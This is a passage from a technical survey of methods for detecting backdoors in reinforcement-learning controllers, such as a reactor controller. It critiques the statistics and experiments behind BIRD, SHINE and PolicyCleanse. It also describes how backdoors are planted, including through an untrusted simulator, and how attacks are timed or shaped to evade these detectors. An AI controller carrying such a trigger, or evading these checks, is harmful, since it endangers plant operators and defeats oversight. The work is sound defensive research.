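When sensors are scaled to 0–1, a sensor that the trigger ignores gets the full interval and adds zero to the measure of size, so the result also shows which sensors matter. For physical triggers, the search can return a false trigger, because the widest harmful box may be the set of overheated states from which no controller could recover. To rule this out, the defender needs some idea of how a clean policy would do in those states.

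A recovered state must also be one that the attack could produce. The simulator won't necessarily check this, since it may accept any starting values and return a rollout. If a chemical enters the reactor only through a feed of 5.1 mol/L and no reaction produces it, its concentration can't rise from 5.1 to 6 mol/L. A search that reports 6 mol/L may have found real unusual behavior in the network, but no batch of feedstock will trigger it. The limits are looser for a falsified reading, which has to fit the sensor's message format and pass any alarms the plant has.

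Often the attacker controls only some of the readings. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks on robots in which the attacker can print a visual patch but can't set the lidar or odometry signals. Those signals differ from run to run, so the trigger has to work across all that variation. A defender can likewise search only over the readings an attacker could influence and average over the rest as they occur in rollouts. In *Stop-and-Go*, Wang and colleagues use the motion of surrounding cars as the trigger, which a malicious driver can partly control, and limit it to what traffic physics allows.

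The surest way to find a reachable state is to search over causes instead of states. The defender varies the feed, the ambient temperature or the upstream unit's settings within realistic limits, and the simulator computes the resulting plant state. Every state found this way has known conditions that produce it, at least in the simulator. However, the search is larger, with 80 unknowns in the upstream example compared with four for a starting state.

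## Scoring a candidate trigger by running the controller

A changed action alone is weak evidence that a candidate trigger found by the search is harmful, because the reactor's controller reads the plant again three minutes later and corrects much of what went wrong.

Suppose a candidate trigger makes the policy close the coolant valve slightly more than it otherwise would, which warms the reactor by 0.5 °C per step. The controller's normal corrections remove a fifth of any temperature error at each step. The same first action could then lead to three different outcomes. If the candidate is applied once, the error shrinks to about 0.05 °C within ten steps. If it stays on, the error climbs toward 2.5 °C, where the corrections balance the extra heat. If the backdoor also stops the policy from correcting, the error reaches 10 °C in an hour.

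### Matched rollouts

To measure the loss of return a candidate causes, the tester runs the policy twice from the same starting state and with the same random disturbances, once with the candidate and once without. The score is the average fall in return over n such pairs:

D = (1/n) · Σᵢ (Gᵢ without − Gᵢ with)

A simulator's disturbances come from a random number generator, and a number called the seed fixes the whole sequence. Using the same seed for both rollouts removes variation that has nothing to do with the trigger, such as a run of poor feedstock. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, derives the gain. If both returns have variance σ² and their correlation is ρ, then

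variance of D = 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n

Independent seeds correspond to ρ = 0, and a negative ρ would make pairing worse than independent runs. With σ = 100 and ρ = 0.9, 20 matched pairs give a standard error of 10. Independent seeds would need 200 pairs to reach the same standard error. In a simulated economy, Sharma measured correlations between 0.68 and 0.99 for policies with and without a basic income. Under one training objective, the 95 percent interval for the effect on wealth inequality excluded zero with shared seeds (−0.052 to −0.027) but not without them (−0.097 to 0.018).

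*DC-Ada* (2026), which adapts the sensors of robot teams, uses shared seeds to reduce both false acceptances and false rejections of a candidate change. Sharing seeds helps more when the rollouts with and without the change stay similar. It therefore helps least with working triggers, which make the rollouts diverge, although these should also cause the largest falls in return.

Giving both rollouts the same seed doesn't guarantee the same disturbances. If the triggered rollout sets off an alarm and the simulator draws an extra random number for the operator's response time, every later draw shifts by one place, and the two plants receive different feed. Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, solves this for language-model agents that use software tools by tying each draw to an event instead of to its place in the sequence. In the reactor, the feed concentration at step 50 would then be the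 same in both rollouts, whatever had happened earlier.

Each pair still needs its own seed, because sharing randomness across rollouts makes their average less precise, even though it makes the differences between them more precise. By a formula in Sakib, if 20 rollouts share disturbances that account for half the variance in return, they estimate the average return only about as well as two independent rollouts.

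### One application or a constant one

Applying the candidate once suits a trigger that appears briefly, while applying it at every step suits a falsified reading that the attacker can hold in place. This choice can greatly change the score. If the reward subtracts the squared temperature error, the candidate in the first example lowers the total reward by 0.7 when applied once and by about 2,460 when applied for 400 steps.

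But a constant sensor offset harms a clean controller too. If the thermometer reads 2.5 °C low, a perfectly good controller will hold the reactor 2.5 °C too hot and lose 2,500 over the same 400 steps. To separate this from a backdoor, the tester has to apply the same candidate to a clean policy:

excess fall = D for the suspect policy − D for a clean policy

The defender could train the clean policy or, with less work, use the conventional controller the plant had before. Neither will react to false readings exactly as a clean copy of the suspect policy would, so a small excess is weak evidence of a trigger. Testing a physical trigger requires the same comparison, with both controllers starting from the suspect state.

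*PNAct* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the numbers for such a comparison. Its simulated robots travel to a goal while avoiding hazards, and a separate safety cost counts violations. The trigger is a fixed arrangement of five vases. It raised one backdoored policy's average cost from 22.9 to 55.2, but raised the cost of a policy trained by the same safety method without a backdoor only from 28.2 to 31.4. The backdoored policy's cost therefore rose by about 29 points more. The clean baseline mattered more for a four-legged robot, where the arrangement raised even a clean policy's reward from 29.0 to 36.2, apparently because the vases themselves made the task easier.

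A tester who has no clean policy for comparison can vary the size of the offset. In the reactor example, a clean controller loses 400 at an offset of 1 °C, 1,600 at 2 °C and 3,600 at 3 °C. A suspect policy that loses 1,600 at 2 °C but 20,000 at 2.5 °C has probably crossed into a region where it behaves differently. A clean network can also react abruptly to unusual readings, so the jump is a reason to investigate further but doesn't prove that someone planted a backdoor.

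### How long to keep watching

A tester who stops too early will miss the harm, but watching for much longer than necessary adds noise from steps the trigger no longer affects. Suppose the harm begins 40 steps after the trigger and lowers the reward by 1 per step for 40 steps, and the difference in reward between matched rollouts has independent random noise at each step, with a standard deviation of 2.

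| Steps observed | Expected fall | Standard deviation | Pairs needed for a fall of three standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 12.6 | no number suffices |
| 60 | 20 | 15.5 | 6 |
| 80 | 40 | 17.9 | 2 |
| 400 | 40 | 40.0 | 9 |

A short window can miss the backdoor completely, which is worse than running the extra rollouts a long window needs. When the delay is unknown, the tester should therefore use a long window, or record the running total and examine several windows. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, harm that occurs 300 steps later keeps only 5 percent of its weight, so an undiscounted sum suits a long window better.

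An attacker who knows the window can also plan around it. Guo and colleagues built backdoored policies that failed slowly enough to escape PolicyCleanse's 50-step window. They took 14 to 59 percent longer to fail than policies with the original backdoors. They were also less effective, and in three of the four games they failed little more often than when the opponent sent no trigger. In these games, a slow collapse gives the robot time to finish the game. A chemical plant runs for months, so failing slowly might weaken an attack there much less.

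### Repeats and outright failures

The number of repeats needed depends on the smallest fall worth finding. If the difference within one pair has standard deviation s, an average fall of Δ equals three standard errors after about 9s²/Δ² pairs. With s = 45, a fall of 50 requires 8 pairs and a fall of 10 requires 183.

Unreliable triggers need more repeats. If a backdoor responds in only one rollout out of ten, it takes 29 repeats to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. Averaging dilutes the damage, so the worst few pairs are worth checking too.

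Task failure can replace the return as the score. In the reactor, a failure might be a temperature above the safety limit. Guo and colleagues count a fall as a failure for their humanoid robots, and Chen and colleagues, in Plan2Cleanse, also count a lost connection in a simulated mobile network. Failures are easy to interpret, and because a good controller seldom fails, a few of them are strong evidence. But this score misses a backdoor that ruins the product by keeping the reactor just below its limit all day. Also, 20 replays without a failure don't prove much, since they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14 percent.

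### The worst of 1,000 candidates

A search tries many candidates and keeps the worst result, so chance alone can produce an impressive score. Suppose a clean controller's returns are normally distributed, and a search gives each of 1,000 harmless candidates one independent rollout. A single return lies more than three standard deviations below the mean with probability 0.00135. The probability that at least one of the 1,000 does so is

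1 − (1 − 0.00135)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74

With a threshold of four standard deviations, the chance that at least one of the 1,000 clean returns falls below it by luck drops to about 3 percent. If the clean returns average −200 with a standard deviation of 20, the worst of the 1,000 will typically be near −265.

Matching the rollouts shrinks these chance results but doesn't eliminate them. With s = 45 and a separate seed for each pair, the largest of 1,000 falls would still be about 145. If every candidate uses the same seed instead, and the rollout without a trigger happens to go unusually well, all 1,000 candidates will look harmful.

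Real returns can have heavier tails than a normal distribution. If a clean plant has an emergency shutdown in 1 percent of rollouts, about ten of 1,000 harmless candidates tested once each will coincide with a shutdown, and no reasonable threshold on the return will exclude them. Repeating each candidate helps, but the threshold must still allow for the number of candidates. Suppose a clean controller fails once in 1,000 rollouts and each candidate gets 20. A given harmless candidate has only about a 0.02 percent chance of coinciding with two or more failures, but the chance that this happens to at least one of 1,000 candidates is 17 percent. Requiring three failures reduces that chance to 0.1 percent.

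Searches that learn from their results make the problem worse, because they return to whatever scored well. Guo and colleagues keep the environment's seed fixed during each PolicyCleanse search, so a candidate may exploit disturbances specific to that seed. The search tree in Plan2Cleanse keeps the highest score found along each branch, which preserves lucky results. Chen and colleagues replay the candidates before accepting them.

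Replaying each promising candidate on seeds the search has never used fixes this. Luck from the search doesn't carry over to new seeds, so a harmless candidate's expected drop in return is zero. Over 20 fresh rollouts, its average return has a standard error of 0.22 standard deviations, so it will fall a full standard deviation below the clean mean about four times in a million. A trigger that lowers the return by three standard deviations will still show a drop close to three.

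A tester who adjusts a failed candidate needs fresh seeds to test it again, because reusing the same 20 would make them part of the search. A real trigger may fail on some seeds, since its effect can depend on the starting state. The share of fresh seeds on which a candidate works is therefore as informative as its average score.

### Errors in the simulator

Matched rollouts cancel some simulator errors. If the simulator slightly overestimates the coolant's effect, it does so in both rollouts, and much of the error disappears from the difference. The errors don't cancel when the trigger drives the plant into unusual states, because only one rollout reaches them. Engineers fit simulators mostly to normal operation, so the model is likely to be least accurate in those states. Chen and colleagues argue that the repair stage of Plan2Cleanse tolerates moderate errors because it only compares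 short rollouts with one another, but a tester looking for delayed harm can't rely on short rollouts.

A few real runs can correct the estimate from many simulated ones. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) tests a policy both on a real robot and in simulation under some conditions, and only in simulation under many more, then computes a confidence interval for real performance. In the simplest version of this idea, if the average fall is 300 across 1,000 simulated pairs, and the falls in ten real pairs are on average 120 smaller than in their simulated counterparts, the corrected estimate is 180. The small number of real pairs limits the estimate's precision. Real runs also require applying a suspected trigger to real equipment, which may be acceptable for a small robot but not for a reactor.

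A simulator can also be made inaccurate deliberately. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called Daze, in which the simulator's developer plants a backdoor without seeing or changing the rewards. During training, the simulator occasionally inserts the trigger into an observation. If the policy responds with the attacker's chosen action, the simulator skips that action and shows the ordinary observation again, so the response doesn't reduce the return. If the policy does anything else, the simulator replaces the policy's actions with random ones for several steps, which lowers the return. On three simulated robot tasks, the resulting policies chose the attacker's action in at least 92 percent of triggered states, and their return without the trigger stayed close to normal.

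Testing in the same simulator can reverse the score. When the simulator inserts the trigger, a backdoored policy takes the harmful action and loses nothing, while a clean policy ignores the trigger and is subjected to the random actions. The harm appears outside the simulator. On real hardware, one robot accelerated into a collision at an intersection and another crashed while carrying a ball to a table. In the published version, the simulator responds this way only to triggers it inserts itself, so a tester who alters the observation outside the simulator would see the harmful action carried out. A more careful attacker could prevent this by checking for signs of a test. Rathbun and colleagues recommend simulators whose code the user can inspect, though they warn that inspection can miss things. Replaying candidates in a second simulator from an unrelated developer would be another check.

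### Harm the reward doesn't measure

In PNAct, Guo and colleagues designed a backdoor that makes the controller break safety limits while still completing the task, a harm the reward does not measure. In one case, the safety cost rose from 22.9 to 55.2, against a limit of 25, while the reward rose from 21.0 to 24.3. A search for the trigger that most reduces return would rank this trigger below a harmless one.

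*BehaviorGuard* makes the broader claim that rewards can look normal while a backdoor is active. In its experiments, two defenses that rely on reward recovered less performance against a "reward-constrained" attack. On a scale where 1 means full recovery, BIRD fell from 0.88 to 0.64 and a related method, SHINE, from 1.07 to 0.72. As *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, the constraint keeps the false rewards used in training within the environment's natural range. It doesn't keep the return normal once the trigger appears in operation. The lower recovery therefore shows only that these defenses work less well against this attack, while PNAct provides direct evidence that the return hides the damage.

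The defender can score other quantities from the same rollouts, such as peak temperature, time outside safety limits, coolant use and valve movements. This requires no extra simulation, but each added measure makes a false alarm more likely. Ten measures on 1,000 candidates make 10,000 comparisons. If these were independent and normally distributed, the probability that a clean controller exceeds four standard deviations on at least one comparison would rise from 3 percent with one measure to 27 percent with ten.

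## Experiments that search with the controller's own value estimates

BIRD uses the policy's own critic to find promising candidate triggers, then uses rollouts to check whether they do harm. Chen and colleagues tested it on Atari games, on teams of units in the strategy game StarCraft, and on robots with continuous observations and actions in the physics simulator MuJoCo.

### Why the critic might reveal the trigger

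Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker altered the training rewards to give the policy a very high false reward whenever it took the harmful action in a triggered state. The critic learned from the same rewards, so in the reactor it might predict a return of −200 in normal operation and +300 inside the trigger region, although the real return from there is −1,500. A change to the readings that sharply raises the critic's prediction is therefore a candidate trigger.

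Searching for states with high predicted value finds the trigger only if the false reward is large. To teach the policy an action, the attacker only has to make it better than the other actions in the triggered state. Suppose a normal state is worth 20, and the attacker adds 1 for shutting the valve in the trigger region and subtracts 1 for any other action. If shutting the valve reduces later reward by 1.5, it is worth 19.5, while any other action is worth 19. The policy learns the backdoor, but the critic rates the triggered state below a normal one, so the search will move away from the trigger.

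### The search

Without its refinements, BIRD's objective is

maximize over Δ:  average over s of Q(s + Δ, π(s + Δ))

where the average runs over states from clean rollouts. Both the policy and the critic receive the altered observation. Zhang and colleagues found that this weakens attacks on ordinary policies, because the plant is really still in s. It makes sense for BIRD because the attacker's training data contained the trigger in the observations, so that is where a poisoned critic learned to respond to it.

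Chen and colleagues treat the observation as a grid of values between 0 and 1, like a small image, and subtract two penalties from the predicted value:

λ₁ · Σ |Δᵢⱼ|  +  λ₂ · Σ [(Δᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − Δᵢⱼ)² + (Δᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − Δᵢⱼ)²]

The first is the L1 norm of the perturbation, and the second is the smoothness penalty. (The published formula adds both terms to the quantity it maximizes, so the weights there must be negative.)

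Instead of adjusting Δ directly, the search adjusts a probability distribution and draws perturbations from it, which Chen and colleagues expect to give less noisy results. Each entry comes from a Beta distribution, which produces numbers between 0 and 1:

p ~ Beta(α, α + f(s)),  Δ = 2p − 1

Δ therefore lies between −1 and 1, the largest change a reading on a 0–1 scale can undergo. The constant α stays fixed, and f is a neural network that reads the current state. Once the search ends, the method replaces p with its mean, which gives

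Δ = −f(s) / (2α + f(s))

With α = 2, an output of f = 0 leaves the reading unchanged, f = 4 lowers it by 0.5, and f = −1 raises it by a third.

Because f depends on the state, the perturbation can vary with the state too. Unlike a fixed shift, it could therefore move readings into the reactor's trigger region from either side. The experiments hardly test this, because the planted patches had a fixed shape and position. When Chen and colleagues tried to plant a moving patch, the attack itself barely worked, lowering the average score in the game Space Invaders only from 580 to 510, or to 445 when the attacker specified the harmful action in advance.

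The search trains f with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm. It draws perturbations, computes each one's score (predicted value minus penalties), and makes the high-scoring ones more likely:

gradient of the average score = average of  score(Δ) · ∇ log P(Δ | s)

The gradient on the right is with respect to the weights of f, so the algorithm never has to differentiate the critic. Chen and colleagues avoid differentiating it because following the critic's gradient could produce a perturbation that inflates the critic's prediction without changing the policy's action. This precaution is only partial, because Δ also enters the critic's state input. If the search happens to draw such a perturbation, it still gets a high score, and only the rollouts can rule it out.

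### Checking the real return

The detector runs the policy several times without the recovered perturbation and several times with it applied at every step. It then computes

φ = (average return with Δ − average return without Δ) / η_max

where η_max is the largest difference in reward the environment allows. The method declares a backdoor if φ is −0.9 or lower. Chen and colleagues chose such a strict threshold to avoid false alarms, because they assume the defender has no clean policies for calibration. They advise adjusting it for policies that do not perform near the optimum.

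η_max is obvious for a game with a fixed range of scores, but not for a reactor that loses reward in proportion to its squared temperature error, because the reactor has no natural worst return. A fall in return of 3,000 gives φ = −0.91 and an alarm if the tester assumes a range of 3,300, but φ = −0.1 if the tester assumes 30,000.

Chen and colleagues expect clean policies to pass because their critics learned only from real rewards, so raising the predicted value should either lead to better actions or have no effect. This reasoning is doubtful for a plant that a controller holds at a set point. The readings with the highest predicted value are those of a plant exactly at its set point, and a perturbation that depends on the state could shift every reading to that point. The shifts would be small, so they would incur little L1 penalty. The controller would then detect no error and would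 not correct the plant's actual deviations.

Suppose that at each step, random disturbances shift the reactor temperature by about 0.5 °C and the controller normally removes a fifth of any error. Over 400 steps, the squared errors add up to about 280. If the controller makes no corrections and the reactor doesn't return to its set point by itself, the total is about 20,000. A clean controller's return could therefore fall very sharply. Comparing it with another clean controller under the same perturbation would expose the false alarm, but BIRD's score does not include this comparison.

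### Detection results

The main experiments covered nine attack scenarios: four Atari games, two StarCraft teams (one trained with QMIX, the other with COMA), and three MuJoCo contests between two robots. For each scenario, Chen and colleagues trained ten policies, five with a backdoor and five without. In three scenarios, they also judged the same recovered triggers by size, counting the nonzero entries of Δ and using the best threshold they could find.

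They report F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of alarms that are right) with recall (the share of backdoors caught). With five policies of each kind, a detector that catches c backdoors and raises a false alarms has

F1 = 2c / (c + a + 5)

| Scenario | Environment | F1, fall in return | F1, trigger size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qbert | Atari | 0.909 | 0.571 |
| COMA | StarCraft | 1.000 | 0.347 |
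| You-Shall-Not-Pass | MuJoCo | 0.667 | 0.263 |

On Qbert, 0.909 corresponds to catching all five backdoors with one false alarm. The COMA result is perfect, but a method that misses up to 45 percent of such backdoors in the long run could still catch five out of five.

The only continuous-control case in the table is You-Shall-Not-Pass, in which one humanoid robot tries to reach a finish line and another tries to block it. BIRD's score of 0.667 could mean that it caught three backdoors with one false alarm, four with three false alarms, or five with five. A detector that flagged every policy would get the same score, so this result isn't evidence that BIRD can tell backdoored continuous controllers from clean ones.

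The trigger-size scores have a different problem. No whole numbers of catches and false alarms among ten policies give 0.347 or 0.263; the nearest possible values are 0.333 and 0.364 for the first and 0.250 and 0.286 for the second. Chen and colleagues don't describe averaging over repeated sets of policies, and averaging wouldn't fully explain the numbers anyway. A size threshold high enough to flag all ten policies scores 0.667 on every set, so the best threshold must average at least that, but all three reported values are lower. The size of the gap between the two columns is therefore unreliable. Separately, Neural Cleanse did poorly in all six scenarios with discrete actions, where it treated each action as a class.

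Results on Space Invaders suggest that the search is noisy. Chen and colleagues varied the shape, size and frequency of the planted trigger, training five new backdoored policies for each variation but reusing the same five clean ones. The F1 score was 1.0 for the default 3 × 3 square, 0.909 for a circle and 0.833 for a 5 × 5 square. With five policies of each kind, these scores must come from zero, one and two false alarms, respectively. A planted trigger cannot affect a clean policy, so if the clean policies were the same, repeated searches on them must have given different results. A defender could run the search several times and see how often it raises an alarm.

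Part of the difficulty in MuJoCo may arise because the planted backdoors reduced performance less there. The table shows performance in the original environment and with the planted trigger, measured by average score for the Atari games and win rate for the rest.

| Scenario | Without trigger | With planted trigger | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 298 | 8 | 97% |
| Space Invaders | 610 | 19 | 97% |
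| Qbert | 13,488 | 150 | 99% |
| Seaquest | 1,719 | 146 | 92% |
| StarCraft, QMIX | 74.4% | 6.5% | 91% |
| StarCraft, COMA | 93.0% | 1.3% | 99% |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 52.8% | 16.5% | 69% |
| Sumo-Humans | 28.9% | 11.2% | 61% |
| Run-To-Goal-Ants | 49.7% | 22.5% | 55% |

The planted trigger cut performance by more than 90 percent in every Atari and StarCraft scenario but in none of the MuJoCo contests. If performance is measured by win rate, even a perfect reconstruction of the You-Shall-Not-Pass trigger would miss the −0.9 threshold. The detector may have used the games' numerical rewards instead, and a recovered perturbation may do more harm than the planted trigger. Still, a threshold that requires near-total collapse is much better at detecting a backdoor that ruins an Atari game than one that makes a robot lose somewhat more often. Loosening it would catch weaker backdoors, but it would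 also flag more clean policies that perform badly when given false readings.

### Critics that never learned the trigger

The MuJoCo backdoors also don't fit BIRD's assumption about training. They come from *BACKDOORL*, in which Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021) build a backdoored policy in three stages. They first train a policy to lose quickly, by reversing the reward and penalizing every step of the game. They then record the actions of a script that plays a normal policy and switches to the losing one when the opponent performs the trigger, which is standing still. Finally, they train a new network with a short-term memory to copy the recorded actions.

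The attacker uses altered rewards to train the losing policy but trains the final network only by imitation, which requires no critic. To run BIRD on that network, the defender must therefore get a critic elsewhere. A critic trained on real rewards will rate triggered states as bad, so maximizing its prediction will steer the search away from the trigger. This may have contributed to the weak result on You-Shall-Not-Pass, though Chen and colleagues don't isolate the cause. BIRD also has to mimic the opponent's behavior by adding numbers to the part of the state that describes the opponent, and a real opponent may be unable to produce the resulting state by moving or standing still.

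A vendor can create the same problem by withholding the critic or by delivering an honest one with a backdoored policy. Chen and colleagues discuss both possibilities only in their supplement, and the detection scores above cover neither. The honest critic is harder to deal with because the defender would have no obvious sign of the substitution. Comparing its predictions with real returns in clean rollouts wouldn't reveal it, since a poisoned critic can also be accurate there.

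A replacement critic, like the one Zhang and colleagues fitted, learns the real consequences of the policy's actions, so it can't recover the missing information about the attacker's false rewards. The defender would have to search for low predicted value instead, which could work but would be a different method from BIRD.

An attacker can also add a backdoor to a finished policy, after the critic has stopped learning. Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025) did this in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* by changing the policy's weights directly. They then applied BIRD, including its repair stage. The table compares the resulting average scores with those for a backdoor planted by altering rewards.

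| Game | Altered rewards, after BIRD | Changed weights, after BIRD |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.0 | −19.9 |
| Breakout | 275 | 16.9 |
| Space Invaders | 548 | 263.5 |

Pong scores run from −21 to 21, so BIRD restored nearly perfect play in one case and left the policy losing almost every point in the other. These scores do not show whether the search or the repair failed, but they are what one would expect if the critic contained no trace of the trigger. All three games are Atari games with discrete actions.

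An attack can also leave rewards unaltered throughout training. In the one that Rathbun and colleagues describe, a policy that takes the attacker's action avoids a loss but earns nothing extra, so nothing in training pushes the critic's prediction for triggered states above normal. They add that their earlier work showed BIRD is easy to evade. *Toward Subspace-Perturbed Trajectory-Aware Backdoor Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists value-function consistency, stealth and efficient poisoning among the properties that attackers have to trade off. A defender therefore can't count on future attacks leaving an obvious sign in the critic's predictions.

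### Finding the trigger in recorded failures

If a backdoor has already caused failures in operation, the recorded episodes contain the trigger. *SHINE* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) searches those episodes for it by explaining why the policy failed. For a single controller, the method needs the policy, recorded observations and actions, and the total reward of each episode, but not a critic or a clean simulator.

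The method starts by finding the steps that mattered most to each episode's outcome. A separate model learns from recorded episodes to predict each episode's total reward, or whether the policy won, using a weighted combination of its steps. In failed episodes, the steps with the largest weights are the most likely to contain the trigger.

The method then looks for the readings that caused the policy's actions at those steps. It multiplies the observation by a mask m, whose entries are 0 or 1, and removes as many readings as it can while keeping the action nearly the same. For a policy with continuous actions, this amounts to

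minimize over m:  average of ‖a − π(m · s)‖ + λ · size of m

where a is the action the policy took at the time. Since gradients don't work on a strict choice between 0 and 1, the search adjusts the probability that each reading stays and uses a smooth approximation of the choice. The average values of the surviving readings become the recovered trigger. When the trigger is another agent's behavior, the method averages them separately for each step and returns a sequence.

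The recordings contain the attacker's target action, so the defender doesn't have to guess it. If the valve shut before an overheating incident, the mask shows which readings were enough to make the policy shut it.

Several details would have to change for the reactor. Masking a pixel in an image turns it black, but masking a thermometer would make it read 0 °C, and the controller would react to that. Rescaling each reading so that its normal average is zero would largely fix this. Yuan and colleagues also discard patch triggers that cover more than a set share of the observation, such as 5 percent. With four sensors, a single reading is 25 percent of the observation, so the limit would have to be higher. Averaging also gives only one point inside the trigger region, though the range of the surviving readings across incidents would roughly indicate the region's width.

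The mask also shows only which readings drive the action. Reactor temperature strongly affects the valve opening in a clean controller too, so the mask would probably keep it whether or not the controller had a backdoor. Yuan and colleagues recommend applying their method, which includes retraining, to any policy, without trying to determine whether it has a backdoor. They found little or no loss of performance when they applied it to clean policies.

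SHINE's results in MuJoCo look better than BIRD's, although the two experiments measure different things. Yuan and colleagues score how closely the recovered trigger matches the planted one, with 1 as a perfect match. They obtained 0.930 on You-Shall-Not-Pass, 0.973 on Sumo-Humans and 0.981 on Run-To-Goal-Ants. You-Shall-Not-Pass was a hard test because many losses had nothing to do with the trigger. The backdoored policy won 49.8 percent of its games in the clean environment and 17.9 percent when the trigger could appear. The game has no ties, so the trigger accounted for only about 39 percent of the losses in the second case.

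Choosing the right steps matters a great deal. On Pong, the repaired policy's rescaled score was 0.728 with the full method and 0.109 when Yuan and colleagues skipped the first stage and explained every recorded step. An attack that delays the harm could interfere with the first stage. In *BLAST*, Fang, Yan and colleagues (2025) spread the trigger over a short sequence of observations, and the bad actions follow during a set period afterward. The steps that best explain a defeat might then contain the bad actions but not the trigger. The first stage also depends on reward to tell failures from successes, which *BehaviorGuard* criticizes in both SHINE and BIRD.

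The main practical limit is that the method needs triggered episodes. On Pong, 20 failed and 180 successful episodes were enough for a match of 0.978, compared with 0.998 for 100 failures and 900 successes. Finding the trigger took about 12 hours on one graphics processor. Collecting 20 failures is harmless in Pong but would be disastrous if each one were an overheated reactor, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that waiting for an attack can be damaging in critical applications. A simulator doesn't remove the problem, because the defender can't produce triggered episodes on purpose without already knowing the trigger.

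Real triggers may also be much rarer than those in the experiments. The lowest frequency Yuan and colleagues tested was a 10 percent chance at each step. At that rate, with three-minute steps, the reactor's trigger would appear about every half hour. If an unusual batch of feedstock produced the trigger twice a year, collecting 20 failures would take ten years.

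## Experiments that need only a simulator

A defender with a simulator can try to provoke failures instead of waiting for them. PolicyCleanse and Plan2Cleanse place the suspect policy in a simulation with another agent, then search for actions by that agent that make the policy fail. Their main tests use BACKDOORL-type backdoors, in which an opponent's movements are the trigger, so they search for movements rather than altered readings.

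### Training an opponent to set off the backdoor

In PolicyCleanse, Guo and colleagues train a new opponent by reinforcement learning while the suspect policy's weights stay fixed. The opponent acts for N steps, and its reward at each step is the negative of the suspect policy's reward R(t). It then stops acting for about 50 steps while the simulation continues. The search adds up the suspect policy's rewards over this waiting period and reverses the sign to get R_sum, which is high when the policy does badly. The opponent's total is

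−Σ γᵗ · R(t) over the first N steps  +  γᴺ · B

where B is +1,000 if R_sum reaches a threshold T and −1,000 if it doesn't. Guo and colleagues set N to 40 for four-legged "ant" robots and 10 for humanoids. With their discount factor of 0.995, the final reward keeps 82 percent of its weight at the first step for ants and 95 percent for humanoids, so it easily outweighs small gains along the way.

The waiting period gives the harm time to develop. It also removes the most common reason for losing, a skilled opponent, because the opponent does nothing during the wait. A clean policy should have little trouble against an idle robot, unless that robot has already knocked it off balance. When Guo and colleagues varied the wait for humanoids, detection improved with longer waits and was best at 50 steps.

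A short wait should be enough to observe these backdoors. In BACKDOORL, Wang and colleagues trained the losing behavior to fail quickly because the network's memory of the trigger fades. That behavior lost in 12 to 51 percent fewer steps than a robot that stood still, and most of the backdoored policy's games lasted 60 to 70 steps.

The threshold matters only for ants, since a humanoid counts as triggered if it falls. For ants, Guo and colleagues run the suspect policy 500 times against an inactive opponent, record R_sum each time, and set

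T = median + 4 × 1.4826 × MAD

which corresponds to an anomaly index of 4. If the 500 values have a median of −50 and a MAD of 10, then T is about 9. The opponent would have to turn a typical gain of 50 into a loss of at least 9.

The defender doesn't need clean policies to set the threshold, because the reference runs use the suspect policy itself. But those runs must not contain the trigger. Wang and colleagues used standing still as their trigger, so 500 runs against a motionless opponent would probably activate the backdoor each time, and the defender would then be comparing failures with other failures. Guo and colleagues planted a different random sequence of movements in each policy, which mostly avoids this problem.

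The all-or-nothing final reward also limits the guidance for the search, because an attempt that falls just short of the threshold gets the same −1,000 as one that has no effect. Until an attempt succeeds, the opponent can learn only from the suspect policy's rewards during the first N steps.

### What many seeds add

Guo and colleagues tested 50 backdoored and 50 clean policies in each of four settings: a race between ants, the same race between humanoids, You-Shall-Not-Pass, and humanoid sumo wrestling. The observations contain 122 numbers for ants and 380 or 395 for humanoids. The opponent controls only its own joints, so the search covers eight numbers per step for an ant and 17 for a humanoid, or 320 and 170 over the whole acting phase. The results therefore don't show that a search could find a trigger by altering 395 readings independently.

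A backdoor may activate from only some starting positions, so Guo and colleagues train a separate opponent for each random seed. The trigger detection success rate, the share of seeds for which the search finds a valid trigger, was at least 11.6 percent for ants and 36.6 percent for humanoids within 2,000 training iterations. The search found no triggers in clean policies.

One successful seed is enough to classify a policy as backdoored. If each seed succeeds independently with probability p, running K seeds detects the backdoor with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

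| Success rate per seed | 1 seed | 3 seeds | 10 seeds | 25 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.6% | 12% | 31% | 71% | 95% |
| 36.6% | 37% | 75% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 80% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

In a separate experiment, Guo and colleagues found that one seed was enough to detect about 80 percent of the backdoored policies in three of the four settings, and that three seeds were enough to detect all of them. This matches only the last of the table's three rows. The lower rates in the other two probably come from harder variants, in which the triggered policy moves at random or stands still instead of losing quickly. A defender who doesn't know the kind of backdoor should plan for about 25 seeds instead of three.

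A full search of 2,500 iterations took about six hours on one graphics processor, but the search usually found a trigger within 1,000 iterations, or about two and a half hours. If these times are for one seed, 25 full searches would take about six days in sequence, though they can also run in parallel.

Finding no false alarms among 50 clean policies is encouraging, but the true false-alarm rate in a given setting could still be as high as 5.8 percent. A more serious problem is that the clean and backdoored policies differ in more than the backdoor. The backdoored policies were networks with memory that learned by imitation. The clean policies all learned by ordinary reinforcement learning, and in three of the four settings they had no memory.

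Copying recorded games can make a policy fragile when its opponent does something unfamiliar, even without a backdoor. The sumo results suggest that this happened, since backdoored policies often fell over when the opponent moved unusually, even when the searching opponent had not yet learned anything. Guo and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to normal opponents. A better control would have been a network with the same memory that learned to imitate only clean games. Without that control, some detections may reflect how the attacker trained the policy rather than the trigger.

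The choice of N also relied on a separate set of backdoored policies. A defender facing a new kind of machine wouldn't have these policies and would have to try several values of N.

### Replacing the opponent with a search tree

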